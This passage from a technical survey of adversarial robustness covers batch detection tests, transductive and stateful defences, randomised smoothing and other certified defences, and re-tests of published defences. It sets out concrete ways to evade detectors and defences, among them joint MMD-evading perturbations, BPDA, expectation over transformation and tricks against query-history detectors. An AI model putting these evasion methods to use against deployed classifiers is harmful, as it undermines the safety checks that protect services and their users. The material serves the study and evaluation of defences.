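where the kernel k measures how similar two inputs are. If the average similarity is 0.6 both within the sets and between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0. If it is only 0.5 between the sets, the result is 0.2.

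Two sets of normal images also differ slightly by chance. To allow for this, the defender pools all the images, repeatedly shuffles them into two new sets, and counts how often the shuffled sets differ at least as much as the original sets. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the defender rejects the batch.

On handwritten digits, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 adversarial images to detect the fast gradient sign method in all 200 repetitions of their test, and 100 to detect an attack that changes about 20 pixels. The test missed a decision-tree attack that changes about one pixel, even with 500 images. It also can't identify which images in a rejected batch are adversarial, so they trained the classifier with an extra label reserved for adversarial examples.

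### Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested both of these methods and eight other detectors, and defeated all ten. The MMD test failed even against their ordinary ℓ2 attack, which is not designed to evade detectors. It failed to flag sets of 100 adversarial digits and, on CIFAR-10, a set of 10,000 adversarial images covering the entire test set.

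The other nine detectors examine one input at a time. Some of them caught the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner added the detector to the attacker's loss and searched for images that would fool both it and the classifier. The table shows how much larger the perturbations had to be for four of the detectors.

| What the detector uses | Dataset | Average ℓ2 change, no detector | Average ℓ2 change, with detector |
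|---|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" label | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How common the image's final-layer activations are | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are randomly switched off | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The random detector in the last row was the hardest to evade. A first attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner then optimised each image against many randomly altered copies of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 this required a perturbation about five times as large as usual, but people still couldn't see it.

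Another detector worked on images of digits because their borders happen to be almost always blank, and ordinary attacks leave faint marks there. It detected no difference between normal and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose pictures fill the frame.

### A better test and a joint attack

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier researchers used the MMD test badly. They used an untuned kernel to compare raw pixels, and they assumed that the images were independent, which is false if an attacker makes several from the same photograph. The paper's version, SAMMD, compares activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, tunes the kernel on part of the data and corrects for dependence between images.

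They also attacked their own test. When they optimised images to evade it and fool the classifier at the same time, only 61% still fooled the classifier, and the test detected the sets anyway. They concluded that evading the test makes adversarial examples less harmful. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, supported this idea with an inequality:

error on adversarial inputs ≤ error on normal inputs + d.

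Here d is twice the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of images, so it lies between 0 and 2. An attacker who reduced d to zero would cause no extra errors. But the MMD test uses a limited number of images to estimate a different distance, and the attacker only has to keep that estimate small.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, showed that this is possible. Their attack chooses the perturbations for 250 images together, so as to

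minimise γ · MMD(G, {x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ}) + Σ L(xᵢ + δᵢ, tᵢ),

where G is a set of normal images, tᵢ is the wrong label chosen for image i, and γ sets the weight on evading detection. Unlike an ordinary attack on a mini-batch, this one doesn't split into separate problems, because the MMD term depends on all the perturbations at once.

The first version of the attack hid the images only at the layer that SAMMD examines. SAMMD then caught 1% of sets of 100, but MMD tests on most earlier layers still caught at least 80%. Kaya and colleagues therefore summed the MMD over all layers.

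On a CIFAR-10 network, SAMMD detected every set of 30 images made with ordinary PGD. It detected almost none of the new attack's sets of 100 and only 6% of its sets of 300, about the same as its false-alarm rate. The network still gave 97% of the new attack's images the attacker's chosen label. The detection rate rose to 78% with sets of 1,000 and another 1,000 images for tuning the kernel.

This network misclassified 6% of normal images and about 96% of the attacked ones, so by the inequality d was at least 0.9. The test missed the difference even though the two distributions were far apart. Gao and colleagues were right that there is a trade-off, but the attack's success rate fell sharply only when the attacker put far more weight on hiding. Raising γ from 32 to 128 cut the detection rate for sets of 300 from 6% to 0.3% and the success rate from 97% to 58%.

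An older attack makes each adversarial image's activations imitate those of one normal image. This works well against detectors that examine images one by one, but when Kaya and colleagues tried it, MMD tests on most layers detected more than 60% of sets of 100 adversarial images. A set can therefore look abnormal even if each image in it looks normal to a single-image detector.

The joint attack also works less well when the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights. When Kaya and colleagues made the images on one ResNet-50 and sent them to another, 46% succeeded. The test on the most revealing layer caught 84% of sets of 100 images.

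### Detecting smaller sets

Waiting for hundreds of images is often impractical. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, got by with far fewer by looking for two other signs of an attack. One is the spread of the activations within a set,

V = 1 − the average similarity between two different images in the set,

which they compare with the spread of a normal set. The other is instability. They add random noise to each image several times and measure how its activations vary, because adversarial examples often lie close to a decision boundary. USAD combines the two measurements.

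The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10 for PGD with a budget of 4/255. The adaptive attack is also designed to keep the measurement used for detection close to normal.

| Test | Attack | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | Ordinary PGD | 29% | 49% | 83% |
| Spread alone | Ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread alone | Adaptive | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| USAD | Ordinary PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% |
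| USAD | Adaptive | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

The spread measurement appears perfect only when nobody tries to evade it. USAD resists evasion much better, apparently because attackers struggle to keep images adversarial while making them stable under noise. However, SAMMD also survived its designers' own adaptive attack before Kaya and colleagues defeated it. The budget here is also about half of theirs, which makes evasion harder.

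Batches that mix clean and attacked images remain difficult. When 40 of 50 images were clean, USAD detected the ordinary attack 35% of the time, and SAMMD's detection rate was no higher than its false-alarm rate. The spread measurement alone detected the attack 78% of the time, so a defender who expects only a few images in a batch to be attacked might prefer it, if the attacker doesn't know about it.

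False alarms are a practical problem too. With a 5% false alarm rate, a service that tests a million images a day in batches of ten would get about 5,000 false alarms daily. The test only detects that a batch differs from the reference set, so it may also reject harmless images, such as pictures from a new camera. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this, though in their experiment harmless changes were easy to tell apart from attacks.

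### Classifiers that adapt to the test inputs

A defender can also use the unlabelled test inputs to change how the classifier answers, an approach called transductive learning. A transductive classifier only has to handle the inputs that have arrived, rather than every input an attacker might send.

In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved a guarantee for this setting. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples and a set of unlabelled test examples, which an attacker with unlimited computing power may choose freely. The algorithm can decline to answer. It is guaranteed to make few errors on the test set and reject few normal inputs if the correct rule belongs to a family with bounded VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is.

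Intervals on a line show why seeing the test set helps. Suppose the correct rule labels numbers between 3 and 6 as positive. In the training data, the largest positive number is 5.9, and the next number above it, 6.2, is negative. Any upper boundary between 5.9 and 6.2 fits the training data. If a classifier puts the boundary at 6.15, an attacker can make it wrong every time by sending only numbers between 6 and 6.15. An algorithm that sees this test set can detect that all the inputs lie in the gap where the training data don't determine the label, and decline to answer. It would reject few normal inputs, because they rarely fall in that gap.

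The guarantee allows the algorithm to reject every adversarial example, so it doesn't ensure correct answers to them. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) develops the theory for robust learning. Deep networks are so flexible that bounds based on VC dimension are usually too loose to be useful for them.

Practical defences of this kind must be tested by attacking them, and it's easy to attack them in the wrong way. Suppose a classifier scores dogs at 1 and cats at −3, and answers "dog" for positive scores. An attacker lowers every dog's score to −0.5, so the classifier calls them all cats. A defence that moves the boundary to the middle of the widest gap in the batch would put it at −1.75 and classify every dog correctly again.

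This defence looks perfect against an attacker who ignores the adaptation, but an attacker who knows about it can add a single image with a score of 6. The widest gap then runs from −0.5 to 6, so the boundary moves to 2.75 and the dogs are classified as cats again. The attacker doesn't have to alter the dogs, because with their scores back at 1 the boundary would be at 3.5, still above them.

With a real network, the attacker faces the same bilevel problem as in attacks on test-time adaptation. One approach is to let a private copy of the defence adapt to the current batch, attack the adapted copy, and repeat. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) introduced new attacks on transductive defences and warned that the attacks might break services that already used such defences.

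Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested defences from a wider class, which includes any defence that runs an optimisation when inputs arrive. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed defence, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect. They also needed extra computation for each answer.

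Zhang and colleagues' 2025 comparison includes three related defences, which use a generative model to clean each image separately. Under attacks on the whole system, they had 33.5%, 46.8% and 55.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same architecture in the comparison had 63.4%.

### Recognising a series of queries

A black-box attacker who sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture leaves a clearer trace. Each version might pass as an ordinary upload, but the series wouldn't. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore proposed a defence that remembers past queries and looks for the process of building an adversarial example. Such a defence is called stateful. For each new query, the service

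1. computes a compact description of the image;
2. compares it with the descriptions of earlier queries;
3. flags the query if it is too similar to what came before.

*Blacklight* (2020) describes each input with a short fingerprint, which keeps the comparison fast. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries, although the attacks needed several thousand to succeed. The researchers also simulated attackers who knew the exact gradient at every query. *Blacklight* detected 100% of those who imitated the Carlini and Wagner attack and 81% of those who imitated PGD. This is a demanding test of how quickly the defence detects attacks, but it tests resistance to evasion less well because a perfect gradient doesn't by itself make successive images less alike.

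An attacker can try to evade detection by making larger changes between queries. This makes gradient estimates less accurate, so the attack may need more queries or fail. The defender can respond by flagging images that are less similar, but will then also flag honest users who upload several photographs of the same watch. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) analysed this trade-off mathematically in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They derived upper limits on detection rates for a general class of image descriptions and studied how the trade-off affects an attack's progress.

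*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) argues that black-box attacks can still evade these defences. A service that openly rejects suspicious queries may make this easier, because the attacker can learn from the rejections how different two images must be to avoid rejection.

Query histories don't help against transfer attacks, such as the one on commercial vision-language models, because the attacker needs to send each finished image only once. The 2019 proposal therefore relied on a separate defence against transfer attacks.

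### Hiding among other people's inputs

A defence that examines many inputs together can detect a small shift in their average or a group of near-copies, neither of which is visible in a single input. But detecting either depends on which other inputs are in the set, and an attacker may be able to influence which ones are included.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, DDAD, runs a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on each batch of 100 images. If the batch passes, the images go to an undefended classifier, and if it fails, a denoising network cleans all of them first. On CIFAR-10, DDAD had 94.2% accuracy on clean images and 67.5% against the researchers' own adaptive attack. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture has 67.3% robust accuracy on RobustBench, so DDAD has no clear advantage in robustness, and unlike that network it has to wait for 100 images.

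The 67.5% seems to come from batches containing only adversarial images. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in clean images, the test often passed batches with a small share of adversarial ones. Accuracy over the whole batch fell from above 90% to about 80% as that share rose towards 30%. If about 15% of a batch were adversarial and the classifier got all of those wrong, accuracy would also be about 80%. An attacker who puts one adversarial image among 99 clean ones would therefore probably face no defence.

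An attacker who only wants to disrupt the service could instead send conspicuous adversarial images so that the batch fails the check. DDAD would then denoise the legitimate images too, which lowers accuracy on them, and a stricter system would reject them. If the service keeps a query history, an attacker might upload near-copies of a popular picture so that the service flags other people who submit it.

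Testing each account's inputs separately would make both tricks harder, but each batch would take longer to fill. An attacker could still open many accounts and send a few images from each.

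## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee for each input

The robust accuracies reported so far are upper limits, since a stronger attack could lower them. A certified defence instead proves, for a particular input, that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the prediction. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists, is a lower limit on true robust accuracy.

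One adversarial example inside the certified region disproves a certificate, but it doesn't refute a reported robust accuracy of 70%, which already allows for failures on 30% of inputs (Jung and Szyller, 2026, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*).

A network may be robust even though nobody can prove it. Deciding exactly whether any perturbation within a given budget can change the prediction is NP-complete for common deep networks, so every known exact method can become impractically slow as the network grows. Certified defences therefore either use bounds that sometimes fail to certify a stable prediction or, like randomised smoothing, use a classifier that is easier to analyse.

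### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise to the image and returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I).

This means that every pixel value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the defender estimates them:

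1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute p, a lower confidence bound on the label's true probability. With the usual settings, p is too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above ½, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The radius, measured in the ℓ2 norm, is

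R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "dog". Then p is about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No perturbation shorter than that can change g's answer.

This simple form assumes that all the remaining probability goes to one other label. If the defender also has an upper bound q on the probability of the second most likely label, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

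### Where the radius comes from

A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. To find out how much it can change, Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier that labels at least a share p of the original copies "dog", and asked which one loses the most votes after the shift. The answer is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Its share of "dog" votes falls to

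Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 1 lowers the share from 99% to about 63%, which is still a majority. The share reaches 50% at a length of 1.16.

The real network can't do worse than this linear classifier, so the proof needs no information about the network's architecture or weights. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who knows the weights. No proof from p alone could give a larger radius, because the linear classifier changes its answer just beyond this one.

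### What a radius of 1.16 covers

On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of one value from 0 to 1, or a change of up to 5/255 in all 3,072 values. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74, so the radius doesn't cover all of them. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows a length of √150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2, and a radius of 1.16 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about three quarters of one brightness step (1/255). A perturbation longer than the radius may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this kind of conversion from ℓ2 nevertheless gave state-of-the-art certified ℓ∞ robustness.

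Large photographs stay recognisable under more noise than small ones, as Cohen and colleagues note, so a defender can raise σ to get a larger radius. But even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, R is at most about 3.8σ. A radius of 12.2 would need a σ above 3, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

*Lipschitz Thinking* stresses that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If g classifies a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees "cat" for every nearby image too. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to f itself. It usually doesn't cover rotations and stickers, which tend to change an image by far more than 1.16. The proof also assumes that f stays the same when the input changes, which doesn't hold if the model adapts to each batch and an attacker can alter other images in it.

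A deployed system can't detect whether an image it receives has already been perturbed, but the guarantee still applies. If the system certifies the received image with radius R, every image within that distance gets the same label, including the original if the attacker's change was smaller than R. An attacker can still make the vote so close that the system returns no label.

### Choosing the amount of noise

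More noise allows a larger certified radius but obscures more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one classifier at three noise levels, using 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

| ℓ2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% |
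| 1.0 | 0% | 28.6% | 19.3% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% |

Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ separately for each image. An attacker's change to the image could alter the chosen σ and invalidate the proof, so they also smooth the network that chooses σ and use the smaller of the two certified radii. After fine-tuning, the method certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 6.7% at radius 2.0. No single σ in the table does well at both radii, though σ = 0.25 is still much better at radius 0.5.

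### Certified accuracy since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, using a base classifier trained on noisy images. Later systems remove most of the noise with a diffusion model before applying a strong classifier. In Sun and colleagues' tests, such a system reached 64.4% and 52.4% at the same radii without fine-tuning. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74% and 64%. All these systems rely on the same theorem, so the gains come from networks that handle noisy images better.

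Certified accuracy remains well below accuracy under attack. The best figure in the table for radius 0.5 is 57.0%, while the adversarially trained WideResNet mentioned earlier scores 84.97% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks of that size. The two figures come from different networks, and part of the gap may be adversarial examples that the attacks missed. Much of it probably comes from the proof, which requires the classifier to work under heavy noise and then assumes the worst possible classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) concludes that smoothing still certifies only small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

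### The cost of thousands of evaluations

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify one from ImageNet. Predicting an ImageNet label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds, because 100 noisy copies of the image are usually enough to find the most common label.

Using fewer copies lowers the largest radius that can be certified. If all n copies get the same label, the best lower bound on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence is p = 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, this limits the radius to 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Certification is still slow on newer hardware because the networks have grown too. In Sun and colleagues' tests, standard smoothing took 14 seconds per image with 10,000 copies, and their own method took 23 seconds.

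Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, offer a weaker guarantee that requires fewer model evaluations. They use a set of unlabelled images to calibrate a test, which then approves or rejects each new prediction after a single noisy evaluation. The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of inputs will have a prediction that an attacker has changed and the test still approves. On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of predictions, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The total number of evaluations, including those for the vote that determines the label, fell from 2,000 to 51.

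An average over inputs suits a service whose attackers can't choose which images to attack. Attackers who can choose may concentrate on the 5%, as in the attacks that pick the easiest photographs.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it reports 76.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3 (the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes), against 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. A jump this large calls for caution, because a linear approximation gives a proof only if its error is also bounded.

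### Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Interval bound propagation avoids random noise altogether. It starts with the range that each pixel value can take within an ℓ∞ budget and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. If a layer computes Wz + b, and its inputs have ranges with midpoints μ and half-widths r, then the outputs have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

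where |W| is W with every entry made positive. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) explains, the aim is a lower bound on the difference between the true label's score and each other score. If all these bounds are positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label. The result is certain, and it takes roughly the work of an ordinary evaluation or two.

The ranges are often far too wide, because the method does not track how numbers depend on each other. Suppose x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one layer copies it into a and b, and the next computes a − b. The true answer is always 0, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such errors can make the bounds useless unless training keeps them small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bounds as the core of all recent state-of-the-art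 methods for such training.

Linear relaxation loses less information because it bounds each number by linear functions of the input, which lets a and b cancel in the example. It still has to replace the network's bends with straight lines above and below them. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) automated the calculation for general architectures and applied it to reduced versions of ImageNet.

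Another approach is to build a network whose scores can't change quickly. If the list of scores changes by at most L times the ℓ2 length of the perturbation, then

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

is a certified radius. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.6, R is about 0.42, and computing it takes one evaluation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with up to two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, their best network certified 55.8% of images at radius 0.42, close to what smoothing achieves at 0.5, and had a higher clean accuracy of 92.7%. On ImageNet at radius 1, the method reached only 22.4%, far below smoothing's 64%. It also can't use standard attention layers, whose output can change arbitrarily fast.

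### Certifying a whole batch against one perturbation

Certificates for separate perturbations also hold against a universal one of the same size, but certifying the images together can prove more. Suppose that δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and that two images keep their correct labels as long as these margins are positive:

first image: 0.5 + δ; second image: 0.5 − δ.

The first image is misclassified when δ is −1 and the second when δ is 1, so neither can be certified individually. Certifying them separately therefore gives a certified accuracy of 0%. But no single δ causes both to be misclassified, so at least one image is classified correctly for any δ, and the certified accuracy under a shared perturbation is 50%. The guarantee doesn't specify which image is classified correctly, because that depends on δ.

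Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, turned this idea into a method. For each image i and wrong label j, linear relaxation gives a bound

margin of the true label over j ≥ aᵢⱼ · δ + bᵢⱼ.

An optimiser then searches for the single δ within the ℓ∞ budget that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds positive. The search uses binary variables, which makes it slow for large problems, but the number of variables depends on the images and labels, not on the size of the network. The table compares certified accuracy on samples of 100 images.

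| Dataset and training | Budget | Separate perturbations | One shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 6/255 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| Digits, ordinary training | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network, adversarial training | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, adversarial training | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

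In the last row, the linear bounds are too loose for the joint search to help. Loose bounds can make a network look much less robust than it is. In another test, Zeng and colleagues certified only 0.3% of images for an undefended network at 16/255, although none of three universal attacks lowered its accuracy by even half a percentage point. Training with interval bounds raised the certified figure to 95.7%. (They label this test CIFAR-10, but the clean accuracies near 99% look more like results on handwritten digits.) *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) develops certified training specifically for shared perturbations.

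An attacker with a universal perturbation will also use it on images outside the certified batch. To cover these, Zeng and colleagues subtract a margin for sampling error from the batch's certified accuracy. At 90% confidence, the margin is about 11 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. This works because the perturbation that does the most damage across all possible images does not depend on which images are sampled. With 1,000 digits and a budget of 6/255, they found with 90% confidence that accuracy on new digits stays above 84.7% under any single shared perturbation.

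## Re-testing published defences

Most published defences have no certificate, so the main evidence for them is that their designers' attacks failed. Other researchers have re-tested many of these defences with better attacks, and accuracy under attack has often dropped to almost zero.

### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make adversarial examples harder for PGD and similar attacks to find but do not remove them.

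| Defence | What it does | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress or rebuild the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | – | 0% |
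| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to neighbouring images | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces a digit with the closest one a generator can draw | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adds examples made on an earlier network | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | – | 47% |

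The rows use different datasets and budgets, so they can't be ranked against each other. Athalye and colleagues count the first six as complete breaks and Defense-GAN as a partial one. They couldn't refute the claims for the two kinds of adversarial training.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

A *shattered* gradient doesn't exist or points in a useless direction, for example because the defence rounds its input. A *stochastic* gradient differs from one calculation to the next because the defence makes random changes. A gradient can also *vanish or explode* when the calculation is very long, for example because the defence runs a network many times in a row.

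As a simple example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classification. The graph of the rounding function is a staircase, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The attacker's gradient is the classifier's gradient multiplied by this slope, so it is zero and PGD stays where it started.

Athalye and colleagues' remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), treats the two halves of the calculation differently. The attacker keeps the real rounding on the forward pass, which computes the scores, but puts a smooth stand-in for it on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Since g(x) is always close to x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. This gives

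∇ₓL(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(z, y), evaluated at z = g(x).

For example, a classifier of two-pixel images might compute the score z₁ − z₂ − 0.1, where z₁ and z₂ are the rounded pixel values, and output "dog" if the score is positive. The stand-in gradient of the score is (1, −1), so the attacker lowers the first pixel and raises the second in steps of 0.01.

| Step | Pixel values | After rounding | Score |
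|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 and 0.36 | 0.50 and 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0.39 and 0.37 | 0.50 and 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0.50 and 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.37 and 0.39 | 0.25 and 0.50 | −0.35 |

The first step does not change the score, but the direction is right, and the label changes at the second step. All three steps fit within a budget of 8/255.

The rounding doesn't even reduce the effect of the attack on average. If pixel values are evenly spread, a change of 8/255 pushes about one in eight of them across a rounding boundary, and each of those changes by 0.25. The average change after rounding is therefore 0.125 × 0.25 ≈ 0.031, the same as the original 8/255.

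BPDA with the identity function defeated rounding and JPEG compression, two of the input transformations in the table, but thermometer encoding needed a different approximation. With ten levels, the encoding turns 0.66 into 1111110000, and the attacker replaces each sudden switch from 0 to 1 with a ramp. The forward pass must still use the real transformation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack on thermometer encoding became many times weaker and the one on PixelDefend stopped working.

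For randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over several random draws at each step:

(1/k) · [∇ₓL(t₁(x), y) + … + ∇ₓL(t_k(x), y)],

where each tᵢ is one random version of the defence. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose that raising a certain pixel value increases the loss in 60% of draws and lowers it by the same amount in the other 40%. A single draw gives the wrong direction 40% of the time, but the average of 101 draws does so only about 2% of the time.

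Random resizing and padding can resize and place a photograph in 12,528 ways, but an attacker needs only a sample of these at each step. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

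To classify a digit x, Defense-GAN searches for the list of numbers z whose generated image G(z) is closest to x, and classifies G(z). Differentiating through that long search gives a useless gradient. Athalye and colleagues instead searched over z for a generated image that was close to x but that the classifier got wrong, so the gradient had to pass through G only once. They always found one, with perturbations about 1.5 times as large as an undefended network requires. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, but Defense-GAN's search is imprecise and alters it. This often undoes the attack, so the imprecision accounts for some of the defence's robustness. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time.

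### Thirteen more defences

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, when Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors. The share rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether the defences had improved as well. They found a stronger attack on every one, including the ten that had already undergone some form of adaptive test. The table shows six of the defences on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others.

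| Defence | Claimed accuracy | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixup inference, with adversarial training | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The last three kept a good part of their accuracy, but this seems to be due to adversarial training. The network used with mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, and ordinary adversarial training on ME-Net's architecture gives over 40%. Adding ME-Net therefore made the network weaker, probably because its designers trained it on examples from too weak an attack. Thermometer encoding had the same problem in 2018. Its designers claimed 80% in combination with adversarial training, but it reached only 30% in the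 re-test, well below adversarial training alone.

Ensemble diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, in the hope that one perturbation won't fool them all. Nothing in it obfuscates gradients. Its designers had simply stopped their attacks too early, after ten steps of ε/10, which can move a pixel across only half of its allowed range. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack one change at a time:

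| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| Second attack, starting from a heavily altered image | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

k-Winners Take All, by contrast, shatters gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss jumps from one flat stretch to another, and the gradient describes only the stretch the image is on. The designers had tried gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and examples transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope over a wider area from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, and 100 steps in the directions this gave were enough.

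An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector, and one version predicts the class whose detector scores highest. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class, "dog", scores 5 and "cat" scores 1, adding 10 to both raises the attacker's objective from 1 to 11, but the prediction is still "dog". More computation wouldn't fix this. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the others, which lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

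The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences replied and confirmed the results. In October 2025, researchers re-tested twelve defences for language models and found that most of them also failed against adaptive attacks.

### Diffusion purification

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN tried to clean an image before classifying it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did this with a diffusion model and called the method DiffPure. It first adds noise to the image,

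x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · η,

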